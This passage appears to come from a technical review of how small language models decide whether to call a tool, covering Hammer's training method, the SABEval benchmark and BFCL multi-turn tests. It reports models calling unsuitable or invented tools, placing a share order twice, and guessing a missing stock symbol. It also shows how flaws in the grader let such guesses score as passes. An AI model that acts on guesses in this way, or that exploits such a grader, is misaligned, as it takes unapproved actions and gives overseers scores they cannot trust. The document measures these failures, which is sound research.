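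Masking and the added examples raised overall scores only modestly. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned the same Qwen models on the 60,000 calls without either. Averaged over five test sets, the 1.5B model scored 52.7% before any of this training, 64.7% after the plain version and 66.2% as Hammer. The 7B model scored 59.8%, 74.5% and 76.2%. Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on tool calls. *ToolPRM* (2025) found a similarly small benefit from masking part of the data for a model that scores calls as another model writes them. Average call accuracy was 84.9% without masking and 85.6% with it.

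Masking also depends on good descriptions, because a model that has learned to read them gains little if a developer writes "Gets data" under every function. Lin and colleagues warn that masking may do harm where descriptions are short. On Tool-Alpaca, a test with very brief descriptions, Hammer-1.5B scored 53.5% and the plain version 53.8%. *Live API-Bench* (2025) tested models with uninformative function names such as `func_12`. Performance dropped by about 3% on a set with detailed descriptions and to nearly zero on two sets of generic tools.

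Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, instead changed the tools to suit the model. They showed the model a tool's description, had it suggest 32 names, and kept the suggestion that most closely resembled the others. The surrounding program can then translate between the new name and the real one. Invented tool names fell by 80%. Llama 3.2 3B correctly recognised 60.6% of requests that no tool could serve, up from 43.6%. Choosing the most frequent suggestion raised this to 65.7%, so the exact selection rule may matter less than using the model's own vocabulary. Renaming needs no training, but a developer has to repeat it for each new model.

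### Removing the correct tool

The second fault that Lin and colleagues describe is that training a model to call functions makes it worse at making no call when no tool fits. To correct this, they sampled 7,500 of the existing examples, deleted the correct function from each list and replaced the label with an empty list, `[]`. For example, if the user asked for Oslo's forecast and the original list held `get_weather`, `get_air_quality` and `find_hotels`, the new example keeps the request but removes `get_weather`, so the correct output is `[]`.

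Removing the right tool from an existing example takes little work because nobody has to write anything. It also avoids the shortcut in When2Call's training data, because the same request appears twice, once with the right tool and a call as the response, and once without that tool and an empty list as the response. The model can't tell from the wording which response is correct, so it has to check the tools.

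The tools that remain are often related to the request, and these are the ones models tend to call by mistake. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports the errors of three fine-tuned models on 240 of BFCL's irrelevance items. In every error, the model called a tool whose name or parameters overlapped with the request. For instance, one model called `lawsuit_search` when asked about traffic laws in Texas.

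Lin and colleagues' evidence for the second fault is contradictory. In one comparison, Hammer-7B correctly made no call on 745 of 1,115 irrelevant requests. A version trained without the 7,500 examples managed 16. The added examples cost little, since the number of relevant requests that the model wrongly rejected rose only from 0 to 35, out of nearly 2,500. But their irrelevance scores for the Qwen models on BFCL look quite different:

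| Base model | Before this training | Trained on calls only, no masking | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 22.9% | 62.3% | 72.2% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 66.6% | 58.2% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.3% | 76.8% | 72.9% |

Training on calls alone lowered only the 4B model's score. The 7B model reached 76.8% without the added examples, which is hard to reconcile with 16 out of 1,115. If both results are correct, masking rather than practice at calling destroyed the 7B model's ability to abstain, but a mistake in one of the comparisons seems at least as likely. The two smaller models support the remedy better, since both gained about ten points over the plain version, although masking could account for part of that.

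### Choosing the share of examples without a tool

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B on sets of 10,000 examples, varying the share of examples from which they had removed the correct tool. As the share rose, irrelevance detection improved and call accuracy fell. The best overall BFCL score came at about 10%, so they included 7,500 such examples in the full training set, or 11% of the total. They present the figure as a guide that may need adjusting for other models and data.

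Because the total stayed at 10,000, each added example of abstaining replaced an example of calling, which could explain some of the loss in call accuracy. *Magnet* (2025), a project on training models for multi-turn conversations, avoided this problem by keeping 28,000 other examples fixed and adding between 2,000 and 10,000 irrelevance examples. Adding more still improved abstention but reduced success in multi-turn tasks, and the best balance was at 15% to 17% irrelevance examples. Neither percentage is a general optimum, since each depends on how the researchers weighted the two abilities.

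The trade-off has persisted in newer small models. *Exploring Weaknesses in Function Call Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the untuned Qwen3-0.6B had better irrelevance detection than versions fine-tuned in several different ways. Another way to handle the trade-off is preference training, which Ross and colleagues used on When2Call.

### Hammer and xLAM in 2024

These are the BFCL scores of September 2024:

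| Model | Call accuracy | Relevance detection | Irrelevance detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer-1.5B | 65.53% | 92.68% | 72.18% |
| xLAM 1.3B | 67.37% | 95.12% | 61.21% |
| Hammer-7B | 78.70% | 92.68% | 72.87% |
| xLAM 7B | 72.77% | 80.49% | 79.76% |

xLAM 7B scored almost seven points higher than Hammer-7B on irrelevance detection, even though Hammer's training data included examples made specifically for that task. xLAM 7B's score was higher partly because it rejected tools too readily. On the 41 relevance items, xLAM 7B failed to make a call 8 times and Hammer-7B 3 times, but this difference is too small to be conclusive. The evidence is much clearer on Nexus Raven, a set of 318 requests that all have a suitable function. xLAM 7B wrongly rejected every function on 186 of these requests, and Hammer-7B did so on 14.

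Complicated functions caused most of these rejections. When the correct function had ten or more parameters, xLAM 7B rejected it all 78 times, while Hammer-7B rejected it 4 times. A developer who looked only at irrelevance detection would have chosen xLAM 7B and discovered this problem later.

At the smaller size, Hammer leads on irrelevance by 11 points and trails slightly on calls. Its base model may explain part of that lead. Lin and colleagues also applied their method to DeepSeek-Coder, the base model for xLAM, and the resulting models called functions more readily than xLAM did. The 1.3B model matched xLAM on call accuracy (67.5% against 67.4%) but scored lower on irrelevance (57.9% against 61.2%). The 7B model scored four points higher than xLAM on calls and almost 13 points lower on irrelevance.

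The smaller models matter more for phones. On OPPO's Find X7 Ultra, a version of Hammer-7B compressed to four bits per parameter used 4.7 gigabytes of memory and processed prompts at 9.4 tokens (word pieces) per second. At that speed, a 1,000-token list of tools would take nearly two minutes to process.

### What an empty list can teach

An empty list clearly signals to the program that there is nothing to run, but it doesn't give a reason. The prompt on the model card, MadeAgents' *Hammer-7b Function Calling Model*, instructs the model to "point it out" if no function can be used or a required parameter is missing. But it then forbids any text outside the structured output and offers `[]` as the only alternative to a call.

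Suppose an assistant has only the `get_weather` tool and receives two requests, "Book me a train to Oslo" and "Will it rain on 12 March?" If the model avoids a bad call on both, it returns an empty list both times. If the program then displays "Sorry, I have no tool for that," the message is correct for the train request but is a false missing-tool report for the weather request, where the assistant only needed the name of a city.

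The model may not return an empty list for the second request anyway. The right tool is missing in all 7,500 added examples, so none of them shows a request where the tool is present but a detail is missing. The example closest to the rain question is an ordinary weather request labeled with a call, which pushes the model more toward filling in a city than toward stopping.

Some of the empty-list labels may also be wrong. In an example prompt from Lin and colleagues, the user asks about current conditions in Sydney. The correct tool fetches weather updates for a city, but another tool in the list fetches the hourly forecast for a named location. If the correct tool were removed, the label would be an empty list even though the hourly forecast could largely answer the question. Training on such cases would teach the model to reject a usable tool. Developers building such a dataset should check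 whether any remaining function can answer the request.

Hammer 2.1, a later version, gives a "non-function call response" when the available tools are irrelevant, according to MadeAgents' *Hammer2.1-7b Function Calling Model*. The sample code includes a `respond` function whose only argument is a message to the user. The model could use that message to ask for the city or explain that it can't book trains, but Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibration is the Bottleneck* that the 7B version almost never asked or refused in multi-turn tests.

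## SABEval: unsuitable tools whose parameters fit the request

Suppose a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store, and the assistant's only tool checks for sales of Nintendo Switch games. The tool needs a game title and a region, and the request contains both. If the model fills them in, the call is valid and runs without an error, but the user may get an answer about the wrong console. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, use this example to introduce structural alignment bias, a tendency to call a tool because details in the request fit its parameters, even though the tool can't help. They also mention a costlier case, in which the user wants a refund and the only tool transfers money.

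SABEval, a test built by Liu and colleagues, always pairs a request with an unsuitable tool whose parameters fit it. Hammer's training examples don't isolate this problem, because removing the correct tool from a list leaves other tools whose parameters may or may not fit the request.

### Wrong function, matching parameters

The definition treats what a tool does separately from what it takes as input. A tool has a function f and a set of parameters P = {p₁, …, pₙ}. A request has a goal g and a set of details A = {a₁, …, aₘ}. Every SABEval case meets both of these conditions:

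semantic irrelevance: f ≢ g

structural alignment: A ≅ P

Semantic irrelevance means that running the tool would not help the user reach the goal. Structural alignment means that each detail in the request is a valid value for a different parameter, and no parameter is left over. In the example, "Spider-Man" pairs with `game_title` and "Canadian" with `region`.

Liu and colleagues count "PlayStation" as part of the goal, not as a detail, although it has no matching parameter. It is the only word in the request that shows the tool is wrong. Because the parameters don't reveal the mismatch, a model has to compare that word with the tool's name or description to decline correctly.

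In many earlier examples of unsuitable tools, the parameters don't fully fit the request. BFCL's triangle item offers a body-mass-index tool, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) prints its full definition, which requires a weight and a height. The triangle's height would fit, but no parameter accepts its base, and the request gives no weight. *APIGen* (2024), the paper on the dataset of that name, pairs a question about the weather in Palo Alto on a certain date with `get_house_price(city)`, which accepts the city but not the date. A model could learn to reject both tools by checking for details that match no parameter, without considering what either tool does.

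### Building the cases from sibling tools

Liu and colleagues took tools from BFCL and ACEBench, another public test of tool calling. They dropped tools with nested parameters and made all the remaining parameters required. They then replaced each tool's specific subject with a placeholder to make a template. One template finds an athlete's profile from a full name, and filling in the placeholder gives versions for basketball, cricket, ice hockey and other sports. These tools take the same input, but none can answer a question meant for another.

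GPT-4o wrote at least five requests for each tool, and each request had to mention the subject and give a value for every parameter. Liu and colleagues then paired requests for one tool with a sibling tool, so a question about a cricketer, for instance, came with the basketball tool. There were 101 templates, with ten sibling pairs per template and five requests per pair, for a total of 5,050 cases. Each case lists only one tool, which can't serve the request, so any call is an error.

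They also made four harder sets by adding one, two, three or four parameters to every template and generating new requests that supplied the extra values. The sibling pairs stayed the same, so each set adds one more parameter that fits the request.

SABEval is a narrower test than the "decline" questions in When2Call, which relate to the listed tools but don't have to match their parameters.

### Counting the first token

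To measure errors, Liu and colleagues look only at the first token that the model is likeliest to write:

tool invocation rate = (number of cases in which the likeliest first token opens a call) / (number of cases)

That token is a special marker for the Qwen3 models and an opening square bracket for the other two models, ToolACE-2.5-8B and Watt-Tool-8B. The method is fast because the model never has to finish its reply, but it would also count a call to an invented tool. Liu and colleagues therefore read the full replies on the original 5,050 cases and found no invented tools, so the errors there are all calls to unsuitable tools.

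As in BFCL's irrelevance test, a reply that doesn't start a function call passes even if its explanation is wrong. One reply from Watt-Tool-8B gives two reasons for not calling the function: the question lacks the required parameters, which is never true in SABEval, and the function covers basketball, not lacrosse.

### How often the models called the wrong tool

For comparison, Liu and colleagues also paired each request with a randomly chosen tool. These are the shares of cases in which each model began a call, with Qwen3's optional thinking mode switched off:

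| Model | Random tool | Sibling tool | Sibling tool with four added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16% | 40.0% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04% | 34.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04% | 41.9% | 90.4% |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12% | 40.7% | 71.5% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00% | 10.5% | 40.0% |

The five models almost never called a random tool. Four of them called the sibling tool on 34% to 42% of requests, and every model called it more often as the number of matching parameters grew. With four added parameters, Qwen3-4B rejected the wrong tool about one time in ten.

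Liu and colleagues argue that earlier tests overestimate models because they mostly pair requests with random tools. This criticism seems to apply less to BFCL. In the run by Sassella and colleagues, Qwen3-4B called a useless tool on about 21% of BFCL's irrelevance items. That is about half its rate on SABEval, but far above the 0.16% rate with random tools. The two teams used different prompts, but BFCL's mismatches must be harder than random ones. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) supports this. In a sample of a fine-tuned model's errors on BFCL's irrelevance items, the model called the tool closest in topic to the request.

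SABEval also doesn't measure how often real users make such requests. If they made up 5% of an assistant's traffic, Qwen3-8B's 34% error rate on them would produce wrong calls on fewer than 2% of all requests. An assistant for one airline or bank might get many more such requests, because users will ask it about other airlines or banks.

### Changing one parameter at a time

A sibling tool resembles the correct tool in more than its parameters. Its name and description are nearly the same, so the high error rates alone don't show that the parameters are to blame. Liu and colleagues tested this by changing one parameter and keeping the request and the tool's name. They used the set with one added parameter, where all the details originally fit, and altered the tool in three ways:

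| Change to the wrong tool | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 53.4% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Add a parameter that the request doesn't mention | 52.9% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Remove a parameter | 33.8% | 26.1% | 35.3% | 41.5% |
| Replace a parameter with an unmentioned one | 32.1% | 23.2% | 29.9% | 34.5% |

The tool is equally useless in all four versions, so a model that chose tools only by their function would call it equally often in each. The drops in wrong calls must therefore come from the changed parameters. Replacement had the largest effect, reducing Watt-Tool-8B's wrong calls by 83%.

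Replacing a parameter also gives the model a second good reason not to call, because the request no longer supplies every value the tool needs. Removing a parameter avoids this problem. Without `region`, the request still supplies the game title that the Switch tool needs, so the call would run. Yet removal cut Qwen3-8B's wrong calls by half. The model then called less often than on the original SABEval set (26.1% against 34.3%), where the tools have the same number of parameters but every detail in the request matches one. The 4B and 14B models show the same pattern. Apparently, a detail that matches no parameter makes these models less likely to call.

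Liu and colleagues had much less effect when they added a parameter that the request gave no value for. Qwen3-8B still began a call on 46.2% of the requests. To complete those calls, it would have to leave out the new parameter or invent an argument for it, so a single reply could combine an unsuitable tool with an invented argument.

The bias also doesn't require a perfect fit. Even after a replacement, Qwen3-8B called the wrong tool on 23.2% of requests, compared with 0.04% for random tools. These calls could come from the parameters that still match, the similar subject, or both.

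Tests that place decoys next to the correct tool suggest the same thing. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested models on 120 tasks with several kinds of decoy. One kind had the same parameters as the real tool but a description saying that its data was out of date. Llama 3.1 8B called it in 14.4% of the tasks where it appeared, and Qwen3-8B in 11.7%. Another kind had renamed parameters and required a value that the model could not supply, such as an access key. Llama called that decoy in 24.5% of tasks, and Qwen3-8B in 29.2%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the parameters, because the warning about old data may have helped the models avoid the first decoy. The results do show that small models sometimes call tools whose requirements they can't meet.

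### Ruling out similar wording

Another possible explanation is that the models call a tool because its text resembles the request. Matching parameters usually increase that resemblance, so Liu and colleagues designed a test to separate the two factors by moving details out of the parameters and into the tool's description.

In the paper's example, a man who overpronates asks for hiking shoes, and the original tool recommends sandals based on `foot_condition` and `gender`. The altered tool recommends "male sandals" and takes only `foot_condition`. Its description now repeats the man's gender from the request, but the model has one fewer parameter to fill.

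They applied this to the tools with four added parameters, moving one to four details per tool. They measured the similarity between tool and request with an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors that software can compare. Moving four details raised the average similarity from 52.3 to 63.1, on a scale where identical texts score 100. Wrong calls fell from 89.8% to 65.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 83.1% to 57.1% for Qwen3-8B. They also fell for the other three models, whereas they would be expected to rise if similar wording were the main cause.

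Matching details in a tool's description may also make models more likely to call it, though less so than matching parameters do. After the change, the tools have as many parameters left to fill as those in the original SABEval set, but Qwen3-8B's error rate is 57.1%, compared with 34.3% on the original set. All five models show such a gap. The comparison is rough because the requests in the two sets differ in length.

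### Two competing pathways

Liu and colleagues next looked for the parts of each model that produce the bias. A language model of this type contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. An attention weight controls how much information a head carries between two particular positions. To find out which weights matter, they scored the model's preference for calling:

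s = log P(token that opens a call) − log P(likeliest word that opens a refusal)

The importance of a weight α is how much s drops when α is set to zero. Suppose the model gives the call token a probability of 60% and the word "I" 30%, so s = log 2 ≈ 0.69. If both probabilities become 45% without the weight, s falls to zero, so the weight's importance is 0.69 in favour of calling. Weights that favour a refusal have negative importance.

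Setting every weight to zero in turn would take far too many runs. Liu and colleagues instead estimated each effect as

importance ≈ α × ∂s/∂α

which needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model for each case. They then added up the results over whole stretches of text, such as the tool definition or the user's request, so that they could compare cases of different lengths.

Many weights affect every reply, whether or not the tool is suitable. To filter these out, Liu and colleagues compared pairs of cases that differ in one respect:

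- To find the connections that check a tool's purpose, they took cases in which the model refused the sibling tool but called the correct one when it was substituted. They looked for connections that favoured refusal much more strongly with the wrong tool than with the right one.
- To find the connections that match parameters, they took cases in which the model called the sibling tool but stopped after they replaced a parameter. Here they looked for connections that favoured calling only while the parameters fitted.

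They used 500 cases of each type and kept the strongest connections, 23 for each pathway in Qwen3-8B. The connections that check the tool's purpose cluster around the user's request. Those that match parameters carry information from the call-formatting instruction to the end of the prompt. When Qwen3-8B called the wrong tool, the purpose-checking pathway was weaker and the parameter-matching pathway stronger than when it refused. This imbalance grew as more parameters fitted the request.

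In ToolACE-2.5-8B and Watt-Tool-8B, the parameter-matching connections do not concentrate at the formatting instruction, even though both models started from Llama 3.1 8B. A developer would therefore have to locate the pathways again for each new model.

### Strengthening one pathway and weakening the other

If these pathways cause the decision, changing their strength should change how often the model calls a tool. Liu and colleagues multiplied the purpose-checking weights by between 1.1 and 1.5 and the parameter-matching weights by between 0.5 and 0.9. They chose the exact values on a separate set of cases, aiming to cut wrong calls by at least 60% while changing calls to the correct tool by no more than 3%. No combination met both criteria for Qwen3-4B, so they raised the 3% limit to 6% for that model.

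The final test used tool templates that had not been used to find the pathways. Rescaling reduced Qwen3-4B's wrong calls from 37.6% to 8.3%, and Qwen3-8B's from 30.4% to 4.3%. On the hardest requests, those with four added parameters, the rate fell from 89.8% to 36.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 82.4% to 11.1% for Qwen3-8B.

SABEval contains no suitable tools, so Liu and colleagues also ran ACEBench, where the model has to choose the right tool and fill in its parameters. On requests that need one call, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 65% to 63% and Qwen3-8B's fell from 71% to 67%. On requests that need several calls at once, Qwen3-4B's rose from 60% to 61% and Qwen3-8B's rose from 62% to 66%. The scores are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 requests in each set. If so, changes of four points are well within chance, and the results rule out a collapse in ordinary tool use but not a modest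 loss.

There is some reason to suspect a loss. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried a different intervention. On every request, they shifted the activity of selected neurons away from calling a tool. In Qwen3-1.7B, this lowered the rate of calls when no tool was listed from 11.4% to 1.1%, but it also lowered the rate of correct calls from 86.7% to 60.0%. The published rates suggest that only about 45 test requests needed a call, but a fall that large is unlikely to be chance. Intervening only when a detector predicted an error avoided this loss.

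Rescaling also requires control over the model's internal calculations, which a developer who uses a model through an outside company's interface doesn't have.

### Simpler remedies

Liu and colleagues compared rescaling with remedies most developers could try first. The results below are for Qwen3-8B on the unseen templates. A dash means they published no score.

| Remedy | Wrong calls, original set | Wrong calls, four added parameters | ACEBench, one call | ACEBench, several calls |
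|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 82.4% | 71% | 62% |
| Refusal instruction | 19.9% | 66.2% | 72% | 66% |
| One worked example | 63.7% | 97.0% | – | – |
| Same idea as a one-sentence rule | 30.5% | 80.0% | – | – |
| Attention rescaling | 4.3% | 11.1% | 67% | 66% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.4% | 4.4% | – | – |

The refusal instruction was "If none of the tools can be used, point it out." It removed about a third of Qwen3-8B's errors on the original set without hurting its performance on ACEBench. It had almost no effect on ToolACE-2.5-8B and Watt-Tool-8B, which is unsurprising because their standard prompts already contain nearly the same sentence.

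Adding one worked example more than doubled the model's wrong calls. The example showed a complete tool definition, a request that the tool couldn't serve and the correct refusal. Liu and colleagues suggest that another full tool definition strengthened the model's tendency to match parameters. They drew the example at random and tested only one, so a different example, or several that mix calls with refusals, might work better. Describing the same kind of mistake in a sentence, without a tool definition, had almost no effect on the original set.

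LoRA fine-tuning gave the lowest error rates, but its effect on ordinary tool use is unknown. Liu and colleagues report ACEBench scores for the instruction and for rescaling, but not for the fine-tuned model. They also don't say whether its training data included requests with a suitable tool. If the data contained only refusals, the model could have learned to refuse nearly everything, and an error rate of 1.4% would then mean little. Ross and colleagues' SFT models lost some call accuracy even though their training data included many calls. A developer repeating the LoRA experiment should include the correct sibling tool in some examples and measure calls on supported requests afterwards.

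### Thinking before the call

Qwen3's thinking mode lets the model write out its reasoning before it replies. Liu and colleagues tested it on 250 cases with one added parameter. The rate of wrong calls fell from 47.2% to 30.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 50.8% to 29.2% for Qwen3-14B. Both models still made more than half as many wrong calls as before, and each reply took longer.

Ke and colleagues found a far larger improvement from thinking mode, which cut Qwen3-4B's wrong calls from 29.7% to 0.7%, but their test covers different mistakes. In another of their experiments, without thinking, the same model made a call in 53.4% of cases with no tool listed but in only 1.1% of cases with one unsuitable tool. Most of the errors that thinking removed were therefore probably calls to invented tools. A few sentences of reasoning may be enough for a model to detect an empty tool list, whereas SABEval requires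 it to detect that a tool with all the right parameters is for the wrong console.

Thinking also made Qwen3-4B miss more of the calls it should have made. With a neutral prompt, missed calls rose only from 17.3% to 19.1%, but with a short, cautious prompt they rose from 2.8% to 15.7%. SABEval can't detect this increase. In these results, thinking is a setting that the developer switches on when running the model, which is different from training a model to reason.

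### Model size and the origin of the bias

A larger Qwen3 model is not a safer choice. On the set with one added parameter, the 8B model made the fewest wrong calls (53.4%) and the 32B model made the most (62.2%). Anand and Chattaraj found that stronger models did much better on some decoys. Six larger commercial models chose the decoy with matching parameters and outdated data in only 2.1% of tasks on average. But those models differ from the small ones in training as well as size, and they chose a decoy that advertised exaggerated abilities in 21.6% of tasks, slightly more often than Llama 3.1 8B did.

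Liu and colleagues leave open whether the bias comes from general pretraining or from later training on tool calls. Their results show that tool training can change it a great deal. ToolACE-2.5-8B and Watt-Tool-8B have the same base model, but ToolACE called the wrong tool almost four times as often. Watt-Tool could still use tools, scoring 84% on ACEBench's single calls against 90% for ToolACE. *Small agents should know what their tools do* fine-tuned a model on data in which every request that matched a tool's topic led to a call. This damaged the model's existing ability to decline, and adding near-miss examples restored it.

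The study also covers only single requests with one tool listed. In a longer conversation, the model could reply that it can check only Switch games and ask whether that would help. But an earlier successful call to the Switch tool might make the model more likely to use it again for a PlayStation game.

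## Withheld tools and missing details in multi-turn conversations

In a real conversation, an assistant may gain a tool halfway through, and a user may leave out a detail and supply it later. BFCL's multi-turn tests simulate both situations. They contain 800 scripted conversations, 200 in each of four sets, in which the model acts on simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a car. In two of the sets, the model has everything it needs. The other two take the same scenarios and add a turn on which something is missing:

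- In the withheld-function set, the tool list lacks a function that the request needs, so the model should decline. On the next turn, the program adds the function and invites the model to try again.
- In the missing-detail set, the user leaves out a required value, for example by asking to buy 100 shares at $150 without naming the stock, so the model should ask. On the next turn, the script supplies the value whether or not the model asked for it.

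Zhao and colleagues ran 26 models on these tests and compared each model's actions with those the situation required. Their results differ sharply from the official scores.

### An order placed twice

In one withheld-function conversation, the user asks to buy Tesla shares while `place_order` is missing from the list. xLAM-2-8B, from a later generation of the xLAM family, looks up the account and the share price with two listed tools. It then writes:

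```
place_order("Buy", "TSLA", 667.92, 150)
```

xLAM-2-8B gets all four arguments right but invents the tool. In an ordinary assistant, the call would fail. BFCL hides only the definition and leaves the function in the simulator, so the order goes through. When the program adds `place_order` on the next turn, the model calls it again. The account now has two orders, each for about $100,000 of shares.

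The model had not yet received a definition of `place_order`, so the name and arguments probably came from its training data. Qi and colleagues' experiments with renamed tools also suggest this, since their models strongly favored particular tool names.

### How a wrong reply can pass

*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes the official grader from its source code. The grader runs a reference set of calls on a second copy of the services. After each turn, the visible state of the model's services must match that of the reference copy, and every result the reference calls returned must appear among the results the model has obtained so far. A turn also fails if the reference contains a call and the model makes none.

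The reference contains no calls on the altered turn, so the grader skips that turn. Each of the two altered sets has 203 such turns out of 934. Calls the model makes on these turns still run, but they affect the score only if they leave the services in the wrong state later. *Critical-State RL* (2026) notes that the grader penalises extra calls that change something but not extra lookups.

Under these rules, the Tesla conversation should fail because the second order makes the two copies differ. But the grader would record only a wrong state on the later turn, not the invented tool. If xLAM-2-8B had placed the order early and then only looked something up on the next turn, the conversation should have passed.

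*Asking Earns Nothing* reports how ten models handled the request for 100 shares of an unnamed stock. Qwen3.6-27B correctly guessed Apple and placed the order. When the script named Apple on the next turn, the model had nothing left to do, so it made no call and failed. GPT-5.4, under an added instruction not to ask questions, invented the ticker symbol "PROM". The simulator rejected the order, the script supplied the real symbol, and the model passed, so the wrong guess scored better than the correct one.

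BFCL's developers added a check of the altered turn on 31 October 2024 and removed it eight days later. They explained that they would instead assess whether the model performs correctly once it has the missing information. That is reasonable to measure, but it gives a model no credit for asking for the information.

The added instruction also raised GPT-5.4's official scores on the two altered sets, by 13.5 and 16 points. Most of the newly passing conversations passed because the model kept working on later turns, where it had previously stopped. But on the missing-detail set, the model tried to change something on 22.8% of the altered turns, up from 11.4%. A developer who chose prompts by the official score would therefore adopt an instruction that makes the model guess twice as often when details are missing.

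### Gold Action Recall

Zhao and colleagues measure the missing behaviour with Gold Action Recall, or GAR. "Gold" is the usual word for a benchmark's correct answer. Each set has one required response: a call in the two unaltered sets, a decline when a function is missing and a question when a detail is missing. Then

GAR = (conversations in which the model gives the required response at least once) / (all conversations)

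Accuracy can exceed GAR because a model can pass without giving the required response. Suppose a model has ten conversations with a missing stock symbol. It asks for the symbol in two of them, and both later pass. In the other eight, it calls `place_order` with a made-up symbol, the simulator rejects the order, and the script supplies the real symbol. Six of those eight then pass. GAR is 2/10, or 20%, and accuracy is 8/10, or 80%.

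The difference gives a minimum for the share of conversations that passed without the required response:

passes without it ≥ accuracy − GAR

On the withheld-function set, xLAM-2-8B passed 147 of 200 conversations and declined in 20, so at least 127 passed without a decline, which Zhao and colleagues call masking. The true number is higher if any of the conversations with a decline failed. Qwen3-8B's pass and decline rates on the same set are almost equal, at 40% and 41%, which is compatible with anything from almost no masking to a great deal.

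### Small models on the altered conversations

In the table, "declined" and "asked" are the GAR figures, and "passed" is the official accuracy. The last three rows show larger commercial models from 2025 and early 2026 for comparison.

| Model | Function withheld: declined | passed | Detail missing: asked | passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.0% | 15.5% | 57.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0% | 36.0% | 78.5% | 26.5% |
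| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% | 41.0% | 84.0% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 1.5% | 53.0% | 2.5% |
| xLAM-2-1B | 6.5% | 35.0% | 21.5% | 37.5% |
| xLAM-2-3B | 12.0% | 57.0% | 15.0% | 56.5% |
| xLAM-2-8B | 10.0% | 73.5% | 19.5% | 65.5% |
| Hammer-2.1-7B | 0.0% | 27.5% | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 12.5% | 30.5% | 39.0% | 30.5% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 22.5% | 42.5% | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40.0% | 47.0% | 97.5% | 41.0% |
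| GPT-5.4 | 65.5% | 52.0% | 44.0% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.5% | 45.5% | 85.0% | 39.5% |

xLAM-2-8B passes far more of these conversations than any of the three commercial models and gives the required response far less often. Its lead is real in one sense, since it usually completes the task once it has the missing piece. For a file search, that may be all a developer wants. For share orders, it's a poor trade.

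The general-purpose Qwen3 models have the opposite problem. Qwen3-8B asked for the missing detail in 84% of conversations but passed only 36%, so it often made a mistake after asking.

### Why models ask more often than they decline

Most models in the table ask for missing details more often than they decline when a tool is missing. In one conversation, the user tells Qwen3-8B to "fill up my car" without giving an amount, and the model asks how many litres. In another, the user wants the tank filled and the engine started, but the refuelling function is missing. The model starts the engine and never mentions the fuel. Zhao and colleagues suggest that asking resembles ordinary conversation, while declining goes against training that rewards tool calls. They don't test this explanation, and Watt-Tool-8B and GPT-5.4 decline more often than they ask.

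GAR's standard for declining is also stricter than BFCL's. *Asking Earns Nothing* reports that BFCL's official task definition accepts a clarifying question or another written follow-up, as long as the model makes no tool call. A model that asked how else it could help with the fuel would pass under BFCL but count as a miss in GAR.

Some requests also contain steps that don't need the withheld function. *Asking Earns Nothing* found 27 such requests among 223 altered turns. In one, the refuelling function was withheld, but starting the engine didn't depend on the fuel. Starting it may be what the user wanted, and the model's mistake is leaving the fuel out of its reply.

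A second measure from the same paper avoids wording altogether. It pairs each altered turn with the same turn in the unaltered conversation and checks whether the model tried to change anything:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of complete turns on which it acts + share of incomplete turns on which it holds back)

A model that always acts scores 50%, as does one that never acts. Qwen3.5-9B scored 76.3% on the pairs with a withheld function and 78.5% on those with a missing detail. The smaller gemma-4-E4B-it scored 65.5% and 70.1%. These gaps of two to five points are much smaller than the 44-point gap between Qwen3-8B's rates of asking and declining. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that models hold back nearly as well when a function is missing as when a detail is missing, and that their replies just aren't worded in a way that counts as declining.

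### Training recipe and model size

Model size has little effect on these behaviors within a family. The rate of asking is between 78.5% and 84% for Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, although it is well below that for the 1.7B model. In the xLAM-2 family, the share of withheld-function conversations that pass rises from 35% at one billion parameters to 76.5% at 70 billion, but the rate of declining stays below 20%. Among models of about the same size from different families, the rate of asking ranges from 0.5% for Hammer-2.1-7B to 84% for Qwen3-8B.

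Families differ in their pretraining as well as their later training, so that range doesn't isolate the effect of later training. ToolACE-2-8B and Watt-Tool-8B offer a better comparison because both started from Llama 3.1 8B. ToolACE asks for the missing detail in 39% of missing-detail conversations and Watt-Tool in 7%, but Watt-Tool declines more often when a function is missing. Their later training must have produced those differences. Zhao and colleagues did not train any models, so they can't say which examples or rewards were responsible.

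Llama 3.1 8B is a weaker reference point than its 41% rate of declining suggests, because it declines nearly as often when every function is available. It declined at least once in 282 of the 800 conversations. Of those 282, 82 were in the withheld-function set and 200 were among the other 600 conversations, a rate of 33%.

### The 200-case audit

Zhao and colleagues checked the automatic labels by auditing 200 conversations. Two instances of the language model Claude Opus 4.7 rated the conversations using fixed written criteria, and a third rater settled disagreements. The paper reports an average Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the two raters applied the criteria consistently, but it is weaker evidence that they were right, because two instances of one model may misread a conversation in the same way.

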